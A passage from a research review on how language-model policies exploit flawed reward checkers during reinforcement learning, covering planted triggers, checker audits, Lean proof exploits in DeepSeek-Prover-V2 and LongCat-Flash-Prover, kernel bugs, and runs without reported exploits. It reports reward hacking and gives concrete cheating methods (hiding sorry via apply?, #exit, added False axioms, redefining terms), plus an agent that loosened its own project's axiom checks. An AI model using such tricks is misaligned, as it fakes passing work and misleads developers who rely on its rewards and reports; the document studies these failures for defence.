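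Chance also affects when an exploit begins. Deng and colleagues used five runs of a training recipe to predict the median onset in five more, and the prediction was off by 23.5% on average. Even if one run shows no exploit for 500 steps, another run with the same checker could develop one before then.

### Alternating with a perfect checker

Egashira and colleagues tested one repair, which was to use the perfect checker in place of the flawed one at regular intervals. When the perfect checker scored one step in ten, most of the runs that had plateaued were only delayed. The "python" run still collapsed on that schedule, slightly more slowly, and recovered only when the perfect checker scored every second step.

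Yet the trigger survived in most of these runs, and the flawed checker's false-positive rate still rose to nearly 100%. Suppose all four responses in a group contain "Certainly" and two are correct. The flawed checker accepts all four, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that step. With the perfect checker, the correct responses get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones get −1. The word appears equally in both, so the policy learns arithmetic from the update but keeps writing "Certainly".

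This can't work the same way for "python", because the behavior that comes with the word replaces the arithmetic. With the one-in-ten schedule, the trigger can spread for nine steps for each step that discourages it. Once every response in a group is wrong, the perfect checker rejects them all, so its advantages are also zero. Occasional correct rewards can therefore only help if they arrive while the policy still solves some of the problems.

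The repair restored accuracy but left the gap in the flawed checker. If a developer later stopped using the perfect checker, the policy would already be writing the trigger in nearly every response, and the flawed checker would accept almost any wrong answer. The repair may also be impractical, since a team uses an imperfect checker mainly because it has no perfect one or because the perfect one is too expensive to run.

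### Can an audit predict the damage before training?

The results on tolerances suggest that an average error rate is the wrong thing to measure. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* tested another measure on the access-control task mentioned earlier, in which the model explains why a program allowed or blocked a request, such as an intern emailing a password to a public website. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so the exact checker can compute which features of a request determined the decision. It rewards explanations that name those features and no others.

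Before training, the researchers audited their seven flawed checkers without using a model. They generated explanations that named, for example, all the right features, half of them, every feature, or only irrelevant ones. They then compared each flawed checker's scores with the exact scores. *Selection error* is the probability that the flawed checker gives the worse of two explanations the higher score, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The *signed gap* is positive if the checker overrates explanations on average and negative if it underrates them.

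The table shows some of the results. The model scored 0.731 before training, and two runs with the exact checker ended at 0.838 and 0.905.

| Flawed checker | Selection error | Signed gap | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores irrelevant features if the rest suffice | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Counts relevant features only | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 |
| Checks the decision, ignores the reasons | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 |
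| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Language-model judge | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 |
| Uses rules with one missing | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 |

With the first two checkers, the policy learned to pad its responses. One late response cited eight features when only three mattered. The third checker had the highest selection error but did less damage, because every response soon passed and 137 of 150 steps produced no update. The audit alone doesn't show this, so the researchers also needed a short trial run to see how often all the rewards in a group were equal.

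The audit predicted the kind of damage fairly well. Checkers that ranked explanations nearly correctly did little harm, even when their scores were far too low. The language-model judge was safe in the one run the researchers tried, as the audit had indicated, although they had informally expected the policy to hack it.

The audit could not predict the size of the losses. The researchers fitted a formula to the first set of runs and applied it to a second implementation. For the first checker in the table, it predicted a loss of 0.311 compared with exact training, but the actual loss was 0.084. For the third, it predicted 0.389, but the actual loss was 0.033. None of the explanations they tested, including numerical precision and the number of trainable parameters, accounted for the smaller losses.

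They also conclude that a checker that overrates explanations does more damage than one that underrates them. In the first set of runs, the second and fourth checkers in the table have almost the same selection error and did about the same damage, and the difference appears only after adjusting for steps without an update. The second implementation supports the claim more directly. The checker that counted only relevant features caused a drop of 0.122, while the one that misread 15% of features caused drops of 0.018 and 0.012 in two runs.

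### Gaps that nobody has thought of

The audit caught padding because the researchers had included padded explanations among their test cases. An audit of the "python" checker would likewise need a test response containing "python". Conditional advantage has the same limitation, since it can't be calculated until someone has named the trigger and can reliably mark the responses that contain it.

Developers also can't get around this by studying the training logs more closely. Moya and colleagues proved that no one can detect accepted errors from the logs without other information about correctness. An alarm based on the logs alone would go off equally often whether or not the checker had accepted any errors.

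A person reading a response can see that "{" can't be the sum of three fractions, so Moya and colleagues recommend having someone check a sample of accepted answers. A small sample will catch a common exploit, but it can easily miss a trigger that appears once in 100,000 responses.

The choice of planted gaps also affects how quickly policies appear to find them. The OLMo phrases all had starting rates of 5% or more, because experimenters can learn nothing from a trigger that never appears in a 500-step run. The access-control runs were even smaller, with eight responses per step for 150 steps, or 1,200 in total. Planted gaps can therefore show what a policy does with a trigger it meets early and often, but not how many much rarer triggers an ordinary checker contains. None of these experiments closed a gap partway through a run and kept training to see whether the policy found another.

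## Lean proof checkers and the invalid proofs they let through

Proof checkers are the strictest rule-based checkers in use, yet policies have still earned rewards from them with invalid proofs. In 2026, a team at the Chinese company Meituan repaired a checker partway through training a model that writes formal proofs, then resumed the run.

### What the kernel checks and what it leaves to other software

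The models in this section write proofs for Lean, which is a *proof assistant*, a program that checks mathematical proofs written in a formal language. The policy receives a theorem statement and has to supply a proof, as in this small example:

`theorem double (n : Nat) : n + n = 2 * n := by omega`

Everything before `:=` is the statement that n + n = 2n for every natural number n. The rest is the proof, which here is one *tactic*, a command that tells Lean to search for a proof of a certain kind.

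Lean runs the tactics and translates the result into a *proof term*, which spells out every inference. A much smaller program, the *kernel*, then checks the term. If the term is valid, Lean adds the theorem to its *environment*, the collection of theorems that later proofs can use. According to *Trace-Tree Magmas* (2026), this separate check means nobody has to trust the software that finds or translates a proof. A faulty tactic may fail to find a proof, but it can't make the kernel accept a false theorem.

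This is much stricter than comparing final answers, because a correct answer with one bad step fails. But the kernel doesn't hand out the rewards. Other software has to send it the proof, find out whether it accepted the theorem, and confirm that this was the theorem the policy was asked to prove. An undeserved reward can therefore have three sources:

- A *kernel fault*: the kernel accepts an invalid inference.
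- A *fault in the surrounding software*: the software reports success although the kernel rejected the proof, never received it, or checked a different theorem.
- A *wrongly stated theorem*: the proof is valid, but the formal statement doesn't express the intended problem.

Lean also lets people write `sorry` in place of an unfinished part of a proof. Lean then accepts the theorem with a warning and records that the theorem depends on an extra *axiom*, a statement assumed without proof. Ordinary Lean mathematics needs only three standard axioms, so listing a theorem's axioms normally reveals any gaps.

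### DeepSeek-Prover-V2: proofs that the kernel never accepted

In April 2025, DeepSeek released two models for writing Lean proofs, one with 671 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, trained both with GRPO and gave a reward of 1 for each proof that Lean verified. Oddly, when neither model wrote out its reasoning, the small one solved more problems than the large one on PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems written in Lean. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the small model solved 23 and the large one 16. The small model solved only 11 when it wrote out its reasoning, even though doing so helped it on other benchmarks.

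The small model also solved 13 problems that the large one had not. Its proofs often used `Cardinal.toNat`, a function that converts the size of a set into a natural number. Ren and colleagues described using this function as a skill the model had discovered through reinforcement learning.

The next day, a Lean user named Wang Jingting questioned the two example proofs in the paper's appendix. The exchange is in *DeepSeek-Prover V2*, a discussion that Jiang (2025) started on the Lean community's chat. Both proofs used a tactic called `apply?` and otherwise seemed to prove nothing of substance. `apply?` searches Lean's library for theorems that could help complete a partial proof. If it can't finish the proof, it prints suggestions and leaves a `sorry`.

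That should have produced a warning. Zhu (2025), in *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors*, worked out why it didn't in Lean 4.9.0, the version DeepSeek used:

1. `apply?` left a gap and marked it as one that Lean had already reported as an error, although Lean had reported nothing.
2. `Cardinal.toNat` caused a real error. Lean sorts types into levels called universes, and the proof involved a universe that the theorem's statement didn't mention.
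3. Lean hid the message about the universe because the message contained the marked gap.
4. The error still stopped Lean from adding the theorem, so Lean never reached the step that warns about `sorry`.

Lean reported no errors or warnings, even though the environment contained no theorem. The kernel had not accepted anything false. The mistake was to treat output without errors or warnings as a successful proof. Huajian Xin, who had worked on DeepSeek's previous prover, said that the earlier prover's checking code relied on warning messages and that the new model probably used the same code.

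Kim Morrison, one of Lean's developers, reduced the trick to a three-line "proof" of `False`, the statement that is false by definition. A policy that had fully learned the trick could have used it on almost any problem, so Jason Rute, another participant, was surprised that it didn't appear more often. One likely reason is that neither half works alone, because `apply?` and the universe error each normally produce a visible message. A policy is much less likely to find this combination by chance than the single brace that fooled the judge in the Huang experiment.

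Several standard checks would also have missed it. The table combines tests by Zhu and others with Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*.

| Check in Lean 4.9.0 | Result for the false proof |
|---|---|
| Reading Lean's messages | No error or warning |
| Building the whole project | Succeeds |
| lean4checker, which rechecks stored theorems with the kernel | Succeeds, because there is no theorem to recheck |
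| Listing the theorem's axioms | Fails, because the theorem doesn't exist |
| SafeVerify, which compares a proof with a reference statement | Fails, because the theorem is missing |

The command that lists a theorem's axioms is meant to reveal a hidden `sorry`. It caught this fault by luck, failing only because it couldn't find the theorem.

### How many results changed

DeepSeek had released 439 proofs for miniF2F, a benchmark of mostly school-level competition problems. Lean users found `apply?` in one of them. The other 438 passed, though one had failed at first because checking it takes about 18 GB of memory. George Tsoukalas, who maintains PutnamBench, ran SafeVerify on the large model's 49 proofs behind DeepSeek's main result for that benchmark, and all of them passed. The total still fell to 47, because the benchmark had misstated two of the problems in ways that made them much too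 easy.

The bug affected the small model's results more. Participants in Jiang's discussion reported that DeepSeek revised its paper in July 2025 to acknowledge that this model had used the bug on several PutnamBench problems. DeepSeek also withdrew the false miniF2F proof and lowered its score in that category from 18 out of 18 to 17. *LeanTree* (2025) names the two Putnam problems from the appendix and suggests that the exploit may explain why the small model sometimes beat the large one. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) counts at least three false proofs. Neither count shows how many of the 13 extra solutions were valid.

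### When did the habit arise?

There is no training curve for this exploit, so we can only infer when it began. Huajian Xin had seen no `apply?` in proofs by the previous model, version 1.5. Ren and colleagues tested both versions in the same environment, so the flaw was probably present for both and only the later model exploited it.

Training began with *expert iteration*, in which the current model attempts unsolved problems and the team adds every proof that Lean accepts to the data for the next model. GRPO came later, with 8,192 proofs per iteration. Finally, the team trained the 7-billion-parameter model on proofs from the earlier stages and gave it its own round of GRPO.

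The withdrawn miniF2F proof suggests that the exploit predates that last round. According to the caption of the table in which the proof appeared, the team collected the solutions to this half of miniF2F during the early, curriculum-based training. They solved 220 of 244 problems at that stage, or 90.2%, the same success rate that Ren and colleagues give for a system that paired a general-purpose model with a 7-billion-parameter prover. The false proof was probably among those 220, so an early small prover may well have written it. Participants in the chat had attributed it to the large model because the table listed that model's results.

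If so, expert iteration could have spread the exploit without any reinforcement learning, since each accepted proof became an example to imitate. This would also fit with the trick showing up when the small model wrote no reasoning, which is the mode that expert iteration trained. The explanation is plausible but unproven. The later GRPO stage could have made the exploit much more common, and the two effects can't be separated without counts from intermediate checkpoints. The case shows that a policy found a real gap unaided, but not that it did so late in a run.

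### LongCat-Flash-Prover: a sudden jump near step 80

*LongCat-Flash-Prover* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026) gives clearer timing. It describes a 560-billion-parameter model that can call Lean while it works. During reinforcement learning, the share of training proofs that passed rose sharply around step 80. This made the team suspicious, and they found that the policy was cheating.

The checking software had tested only two things. Lean had to compile the file without errors or gaps, and the target theorem had to match the original. The policy could write whatever it liked in the rest of the file, because real proofs often need extra definitions and helper theorems. The team found nine patterns of cheating, which fall into five groups:

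| What the policy did | Example |
|---|---|
| Replaced the theorem | Proved a trivial statement under the original name |
| Stopped Lean early | Put `#exit` above the theorem, so Lean never read it |
| Added an assumption | Declared `False` as an axiom, or added a contradictory premise as a global variable |
| Changed what the statement meant | Redefined a term, a number or a relation that the problem uses |
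| Changed how Lean worked | Added new syntax to hide errors, or used `unsafe` to allow circular reasoning |

The fourth group shows why comparing the theorem's text wasn't enough. One Putnam problem concerns the divisors of 2025ⁿ − 15ⁿ. In the team's illustration, the proof first redefines "divides" so that every number divides every other, which makes the theorem trivial without changing its text.

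The team's repair, which it calls *legality detection*, converts both the original problem and the submitted proof into syntax trees and rejects files that contain any of the nine patterns. (A separate *consistency* check, in which two language models vote, tests whether a Lean statement matches a problem in ordinary language.) The team then restarted training from step 80 with the repaired reward. The pass-rate curve no longer shot up, and the team took 1,024 training problems to compare the two policies:

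| Proofs that pass | Original reward, step 100 | Repaired reward, step 96 |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's compiler | 1,003 (97.9%) | 715 (69.8%) |
| Compiler and theorem match | 999 (97.6%) | 702 (68.6%) |
| Compiler, theorem match and syntax trees | 286 (27.9%) | 499 (48.7%) |

Under the old reward, 713 of the 999 proofs that earned credit were fake. The cheating also displaced valid proofs, since the other policy produced many more of them after about the same amount of training.

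The repaired policy still cheated, though. Of its 702 proofs that met the old standard, 203 (29%) failed the new check. These proofs earned no reward, so training should have been discouraging them. Some of the cheating may have carried over from before the restart, since it was already rising sharply around step 80 and the policy saved at the checkpoint had probably learned it by then.

This is the closest case so far to a documented exploit of a hardened rule-based checker. The code was rule-based and already had one defence against substituted theorems, the false positives grew with training, and a separate check exposed them. But the team describes the original software as an existing open-source pipeline, so the theorem comparison may not have been a response to an earlier exploit. Step 80 is also not very late, and it is hard to compare with other runs because the account doesn't include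 a batch size.

The counts are weaker evidence that the repair held, because they cover only 16 steps after the restart, a fifth of the time that the first exploit took to appear. The syntax check also supplied both the reward and the final score, so a proof using a tenth pattern that the check missed would count as valid. The repaired train-puzzle run by Helff and colleagues has the same weakness.

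A list of forbidden patterns catches only the tricks its writers anticipated. SafeVerify instead compares the submitted statement with the reference after Lean has processed both, so it detects a change in meaning however the change was made. In Jiang's discussion, a user redefined the square-root symbol so that √x meant x, and then "proved" that √2 = 2. SafeVerify rejected the proof because its processed statement didn't match the reference.

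### ProofGate's audit of released proofs

*ProofGate* (Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu) audited public proofs from three well-known provers, including 438 miniF2F proofs from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and 197 from Kimina-Prover-72B. None of these 635 proofs contained a `sorry`, and all passed under a standard that trusts both Lean's compiler and its kernel. Under a stricter standard that trusts only the kernel, 11 Kimina proofs failed because they used `native_decide`. This tactic runs a compiled program and accepts its answer, so a compiler bug could let a false theorem pass.

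Those 11 proofs may still be correct. A year earlier, *A more robust RL pipeline?* (GasStationManager, 2025) also reported 11 Kimina proofs that used `native_decide`. The pseudonymous developer examined one example with OpenAI's o3, and there the tactic only counted the members of a small set.

The perfect score is reassuring about those proofs but is poor evidence about training. The figure of 438 matches DeepSeek's original 439 minus the one it withdrew, so the audit apparently began after the known fake had been removed. Companies also publish only a selection of successful proofs, whereas an exploit develops among the thousands of attempts in each training step. The third prover, Goedel-Prover-V2, had no proofs to audit, because its "released proofs" were just the benchmark statements with `sorry` in place of a proof.

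Yang and colleagues also estimated how often the Lean statement failed to match the original problem, and got 15.2% for DeepSeek's miniF2F test problems. This is close to a rate that human experts had found in another project. The estimate comes from a language model that scores how similar two texts are, which is a crude way to compare mathematics because leaving out the word "positive" can make a problem trivial while barely changing its wording. The agreement with the experts' rate is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the model flagged the same problems as the experts would.

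### The kernel bugs of summer 2026

In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* reported that both Lean and nanoda, an independently written checker, had accepted it. The Lean project's own notice, The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), confirms that Lean's kernel had a real bug and adds that Kumar had combined it with an unrelated bug in nanoda.

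The kernel fault concerned definitions of new data types. Some definitions take an argument they never use. In certain nested definitions, the kernel dropped such arguments before checking them, so a writer could put an invalid expression there. Openwall (2026) published a demonstration that proves 0 = 1. Lean lists no axioms for this proof, so the axiom listing that exposed DeepSeek's false proofs would not have exposed it. Lean's own rechecking tool also accepts the proof. According to *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576*, the developers pushed a fix an hour after receiving the report.

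Kumar's bug was one of several kernel faults that the Lean project fixed that summer. The table shows four of them, with Kumar's in the second row. The Lean project recommends the tool Comparator for checking proofs from untrusted sources.

| Release | Fault | Could a false proof pass comparator? |
|---|---|---|
| 4.32.1, 22 July | Stray variables in some definitions | No |
| 4.32.2, 28 July | Unchecked unused arguments | Yes |
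| 4.33.0, 10 August | Misjudged universe levels | Yes |
| 4.33.0, 10 August | Clashes with the kernel's internal names | No |

No report describes a policy finding any of these during training. People found the first two deliberately. Patrick Hulin used GPT-5.6 Sol to find the first, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), and Kumar found the second with AI assistance. Both bugs require a program that manipulates Lean from inside the file. The LongCat policy had already learned to add its own syntax to hide errors, so a future policy might find such a bug if its training software allowed this kind of code.

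### Which faults can repair exhaust?

Kernel faults look the most promising to prevent, because the kernel is small and its job has an exact mathematical definition, so programmers can in principle prove that it is correct. Kumar co-wrote Candle, a proof checker verified this way, according to *can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug a wager* (2026). Running two independently written kernels also helps, because a false proof then has to pass both, although Kumar got one past both.

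It's hard to say how close Lean's kernel is to this goal. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists fixes for five soundness problems, including the two from July. Eleven days later, its *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) closed another gap in the checks on data types. One would expect a burst of discoveries when people start looking hard, whether few or many bugs remain.

Repairing the surrounding software one fault at a time seems hopeless, because it is large and changes constantly. The bug behind DeepSeek's false proofs had largely disappeared by Lean 4.13, as a side effect of a change to other code. Zhu then found a variant that still worked, which the developers fixed in 4.20. Version 4.19 had meanwhile introduced a different bug that could hide a `sorry` from the axiom listing. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), published in September by the security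 company Trail of Bits, presents a nonsensical proof that Lean displayed as checked because of a fault in a function for cutting up text, outside the kernel.

The better remedy is to stop depending on most of this software. GasStationManager worried in 2025 that policies and proof checkers would be in a constant arms race. Rute replied that the software worth attacking could shrink to a small amount of closely inspected code that rechecks the proof with the kernel, confirms that the right theorem is present, and allows only the standard axioms. Comparator now does much of this, and it would have stopped DeepSeek's false proofs and most of the LongCat cheats. That supports Rute's view, although two of the summer's kernel bugs got through comparator.

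The model also must not be able to change the settings of such a tool. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes an AI agent that relaxed the list of permitted axioms in its own project's checks. Another audit caught the change after fourteen minutes.

GasStationManager also proposed mixing false theorems into the training problems, so that any "proof" of one would reveal a fault. This could expose an exploit that nobody had imagined, which a list of forbidden patterns cannot do. Rute objected that a model may not seriously attempt an obviously false statement. Having language models read accepted proofs is less promising. When GasStationManager tried it, o3 and Claude Opus 4 both spotted the `apply?` in DeepSeek's false proof but also rejected a valid proof.

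None of this helps when the theorem itself is stated wrongly. DeepSeek's revised paper includes a problem from CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems, whose stated assumptions contradicted each other. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the model's proof was valid but showed nothing about the intended problem.

Experts can correct the statements in a fixed benchmark one at a time, as Tsoukalas did for the two Putnam statements. Training needs far more statements than experts can read, so developers increasingly have models write them. The LongCat team trains its policy to translate problems into Lean as well as to prove theorems, and two language models vote on whether each translation is faithful. A policy could earn the reward for translation by writing a subtly easier theorem that the judges accept, and improving the kernel would not prevent this.

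## Long training runs in which no exploit was reported

Several long runs on math problems had no reported exploit, though some had more steps and more responses than any of the exploited runs. Their value as evidence depends on whether the teams could have detected an exploit. Huang and colleagues could have, because they compared the checker reward with an oracle reward. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B with Math-Verify alone, the two rewards stayed close throughout. Most other teams published only benchmark scores.

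### JustRL: a string checker and nine million responses

JustRL, by He and colleagues, set out to show that small models don't need elaborate training schedules. It trained two 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning models, one from DeepSeek and one called OpenMath-Nemotron, on problems from DAPO-Math-17k and kept every setting fixed. The checker was DAPO's, which the paper describes as "string-matching, no SymPy". The prompt asks for a boxed answer, so the runs probably used the checker's strict mode. The DeepSeek model trained for 4,380 steps (9.0 million responses) and the Nemotron model for 3,440 steps (7.0 million responses).

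Both models improved on all nine math benchmarks. The DeepSeek model's average rose from 37.7% to 54.9%, and the Nemotron model's from 56.7% to 64.3%. The DeepSeek model's mean training reward rose from about −0.6 to +0.4 without a sudden jump. If each response scored +1 or −1, as in the original DAPO recipe, the share of responses the checker accepted rose from about 20% to 70%.

During training, He and colleagues tracked the reward, response length and the policy's *entropy*, which measures how varied its word choices are. They published no oracle reward, but they graded the benchmarks with a different checker from the one used in training. This second checker was a set of rules from another project, POLARIS, backed by CompassVerifier-3B, a small language model trained to judge answers. Using a different checker is a useful precaution, because the same programs often supply both training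 rewards and benchmark scores, as Xin points out, and an exploit could then raise both.

The benchmark scores rule out a collapse but not a milder exploit. Qwen's accuracy still more than tripled when Egashira and colleagues deliberately added a 10% tolerance to the answer checker.

Comparing the training reward with benchmark scores doesn't help much either, because a policy can also raise its training reward by memorising answers. At 256 problems per step, the DeepSeek model went through the 17,000 training problems about 66 times. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *DAPO* that the final training reward often had little correlation with accuracy on other problems, which they attributed to overfitting. A memorised answer is still correct, so only an oracle reward on the training responses could distinguish memorising from exploiting.

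### Two changes that lowered JustRL's score

He and colleagues also trained the DeepSeek model with two variants of the recipe, for more than 3,000 steps each. One added a penalty for very long responses. The other added the same penalty and replaced the string checker with DeepScaleR's more permissive one to reduce false negatives. The table shows accuracy on AIME 2024.

| | String checker | DeepScaleR checker |
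|---|---|---|
| No length penalty | 55% | Not run |
| Length penalty | 50% | 45% |

The differences appeared only after about 2,000 steps, according to He and colleagues, so a shorter comparison would have missed them.

Entropy fell to about 0.5 or 0.6 in both variants, against 1.2 to 1.4 in the original run. He and colleagues conclude that the length penalty pushed the policy into short responses before it had explored enough. They offer two possible reasons for the further drop with the permissive checker. A strict checker gives fewer perfect scores, which may leave more for the policy to learn from, since in GRPO a group in which all eight responses pass provides no learning signal. Strict formatting might also force the policy to calculate more carefully, an incentive that disappears when the checker tolerates mistakes.

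The first reason is only partly convincing, because a permissive checker also recovers a training signal from groups in which the strict one rejected every response. Xu and colleagues saw a benefit from this with TinyV. The second reason is an untested guess about the policy's internal computation.

An undetected exploit would also fit the results. Skywork's comparison found that the DeepScaleR checker accepts some wrong answers. A policy that learned to produce them could level off at a lower AIME score, as the policies with planted gaps did. The low entropy isn't evidence either way, because it fell just as far with the string checker and the penalty. Without the fourth run, it is unclear whether the permissive checker is harmful alone or only with the penalty. The differences are also small. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so five points is one and a half problems.

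Rescoring the training responses from the 45% run with the string checker would be a test that takes little effort. Every reference answer is a whole number, and the string checker accepts almost no wrong answers. If the share of responses that pass only the DeepScaleR checker grew during training, reading a few dozen of them could show whether they were badly formatted correct answers or an exploit.

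### A 32-billion-parameter model on the same problems

In *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B on DAPO-Math-17k for 3,000 steps, using 81,204 GPU-hours. Each step had 256 problems with eight responses each, for a total of about 6.1 million responses. Their method keeps training from eliminating rare but useful words such as "wait" and "perhaps", which often begin a new line of reasoning. The run's benchmark curve shows no collapse.

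The method protects only words that are fairly plausible in context and filters out the rest as noise, probably including a stray brace in place of an answer. Continued exploration may therefore have given the policy few extra chances to find a gap that such outputs exploit, so the clean result may be less impressive than it seems.

The evidence again consists of benchmark scores. Huang, Xu and colleagues name Math-Verify as an example of a rule-based reward, but they describe only the benchmarks and sampling settings used in their evaluation, not the grader. In the shorter comparison runs, they reported each method's best score and stopped any run whose accuracy fell by more than 10%. They attribute the collapses to lost exploration or amplified noise. They may well be right, but an exploit can produce the same drop in benchmark scores.

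### How whole-number answers simplify checking

JustRL and the 32-billion-parameter run have the same training problems, which leave a policy little to exploit. Yu and colleagues found it hard to write rules that could parse every kind of answer, so they selected and rewrote problems until every answer was an integer. To rewrite a problem, a language model identified the form of the original answer, restated the problem, solved the new version and gave an integer.

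Using whole-number answers removes most of the parsing and equivalence questions. A whole number has no LaTeX structure to lose, no order of elements and no rounding, so the checker can compare characters without a tolerance or symbolic algebra. The remaining risks are mostly wrong reference answers, lucky guesses and mistakes in extracting the final answer from the response.

The rewriting can introduce errors, as an example from Yu and colleagues shows. The original problem is to find the smallest x that satisfies x² + y² − 22x − 16y + 113 = 0, and the listed answer is 11 − 2√6. The rewritten problem is to find k + m + n, given that the smallest x has the form k − m√n, where k, m and n are integers. The new answer is 19.

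The original key is wrong because it swaps the 2 and the 6. Completing the squares gives (x − 11)² + (y − 8)² = 72, so the smallest x is 11 − √72 = 11 − 6√2. The sum is 19 either way.

| Policy's value for x | Is it correct? | k + m + n | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 − 6√2 | Yes | 19 | Yes |
| 11 − 2√6 | No | 19 | Yes |
| 11 − √72 | Yes | 84 | No |

The last row fails because the rewritten problem doesn't require the simplest form. The checker compares the integers correctly in all three cases, so repairing it wouldn't help.

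Using only such problems also excludes mathematics whose answers don't reduce naturally to one number, such as intervals, matrices, piecewise functions and proofs. Aggarwal and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with three different checkers and found that a strong language-model checker became highly important when answers were harder to verify. Their easier training set, DeepScaleR, has many numerical answers. A policy trained only on problems with integer answers gets no direct practice in writing more complicated answers, and the lack of reported exploits in its training is weak evidence about checkers that have to grade them.

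### Zhang's comparison of leaky and hardened tests

The best-controlled evidence of an unexploited gap comes from programming. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) used MBPP, a set of short Python tasks with about three tests each, and MBPP+, an extended version that adds about 105 tests per task. Zhang trained one copy of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with the original tests and another with only the extra tests, for 400 steps each, and repeated the pair with five random seeds. Before training, Zhang fixed the main hypotheses and how large a loss would count as harmful.

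The original tests accepted many programs that failed the extra tests, and they inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. Yet on 292 held-out tasks, the models trained with the extra tests were only 0.20 points more accurate. The one-sided 95% upper bound on that difference was 0.75 points, half the limit Zhang had set for the loss.

Zhang ran the extra tests on every training response, so this experiment did track an oracle reward. The oracle was imperfect. Zhang audited all 2,821 accepted programs that failed the extra tests and judged 47.57% to be wrong. The others included correct programs that a faulty extra test rejected. Zhang also used the extra tests to grade the held-out tasks.

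Accepted programs that failed the extra tests made up about 15% of rewarded responses at both the start and the end of training. To see whether an exploit would develop later, Zhang trained two other small models for 800 steps, with three seeds for each set of tests. The share still did not grow. The experiment had enough data to detect a modest rise for the DeepSeek model, but it would have missed a four-percentage-point rise for the Llama model about 63% of the time.

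Each step in these runs produced only 16 responses, since the 2,821 programs were 8.82% of all responses in five runs of 400 steps. An 800-step run therefore produced about 12,800 responses, fewer than two iterations of the Huang run that ended in the brace exploit. Each of the 250 training tasks came up only about six times, which gave the policy little opportunity to learn a wrong program that earns a reward on a single task.

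| Run | Responses | Oracle reward tracked? | Benchmark grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| JustRL, DeepSeek model | 9.0 million | No | POLARIS rules and CompassVerifier-3B |
| JustRL, Nemotron model | 7.0 million | No | POLARIS rules and CompassVerifier-3B |
| Huang, Xu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-32B | 6.1 million | No | Not named |
| Zhang, 800 steps | 12,800 per run | Yes, with the extra tests | The extra tests |

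### Why a policy may leave a gap alone

Wrong programs did earn rewards through the gap in Zhang's experiment. In 12% to 14% of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program failed the extra tests, so those programs received all the positive advantage. But a wrong program for one task is usually useless for another. On the task that most persistently produced wrong programs, all 55 that Zhang confirmed as wrong were different. The untrained models already made the same kinds of mistake, and training didn't turn them into a general method for passing. By contrast, the single brace and the list of eastbound trains worked on many problems.

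GRPO also has no reason to prefer the wrong programs when correct ones in the same group pass too. Gupta and Joshi describe the average effect with a simple formula. If a checker accepts a share ρ⁺ of wrong answers and rejects a share ρ⁻ of correct ones, the learning signal shrinks by the factor

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

In Zhang's main experiment, the original tests accepted about 18% of the programs that the fuller testing rejected. If the original tests rarely rejected correct programs, J was about 0.8, so training still pushed the policy towards correct programs, though more weakly. The formula assumes random errors, so it doesn't apply once the policy can learn a trigger for those errors.

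A checker can also have a gap that gives the policy no extra reward. In its default mode, the DAPO checker that NVIDIA distributes keeps only the first expression between dollar signs on the answer line. If a response ends with "Answer: $12$ or $15$", the code extracts 12 and ignores 15. It accepts this hedged answer when the reference is 12, which is arguably a false positive, but the policy would have earned the same reward by writing 12 alone.

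### Quiet repairs and uneventful runs

The published record probably omits many exploits. A team that finds one can repair the checker, restart the run and describe only the version that worked. Yu and colleagues complain that the reports on leading reasoning models conceal key training details. Sometimes the only trace of a repair is in a code repository. One commit in AReaL, a training library from inclusionAI, is titled "fix math reward verifier", which could describe a response to an exploit or an ordinary bug fix. The commit message lists one bug that a policy could not exploit, a reward that was always −5.

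Informal accounts can also use the term "reward hacking" too loosely. In *JustTinker*, a small project based on JustRL, Guanghan Ning (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model that collapsed after about step 120. Its responses grew to as many as 35,000 characters of repetition, and accuracy fell from above 80% to between 10% and 28%. Ning calls this reward hacking, but it wasn't a checker exploit, because the checker wasn't accepting the repetitive responses. By Ning's account, some long responses happened to be correct, and training reinforced their length. The collapse does show that JustRL's recipe isn't stable with every model.

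Researchers' interests also bias the published record toward exploits. An exploit can be the subject of a paper, while an uneventful run is usually published only if it set a record or demonstrated a new method. Nobody knows how many ordinary runs finished without trouble, so dividing known exploits by known runs would not give a meaningful rate.

The published clean runs are also a biased sample. For example, He and colleagues presented JustRL as a recipe because it trained smoothly, and they would have been unlikely to do so if the run had collapsed. There are also very few published clean runs. If half of all long runs with rule-based checkers developed a visible exploit, four clean runs in a row, such as the two JustRL runs, the Qwen2.5-32B run and the Math-Verify run by Huang and colleagues, would still happen by chance one time in sixteen, even without selection.

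## Does patching a checker converge? Models and direct tests

A run without a reported exploit may have had a checker with no gap in the policy's reach, or it may have ended before the policy came across one. Probability gives a rough idea of how long that can take. Suppose each rollout has a probability p of containing a particular trigger, and each training step uses N rollouts. The trigger then turns up pN times per step on average, so the expected wait for its first appearance is about

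1/(pN) steps

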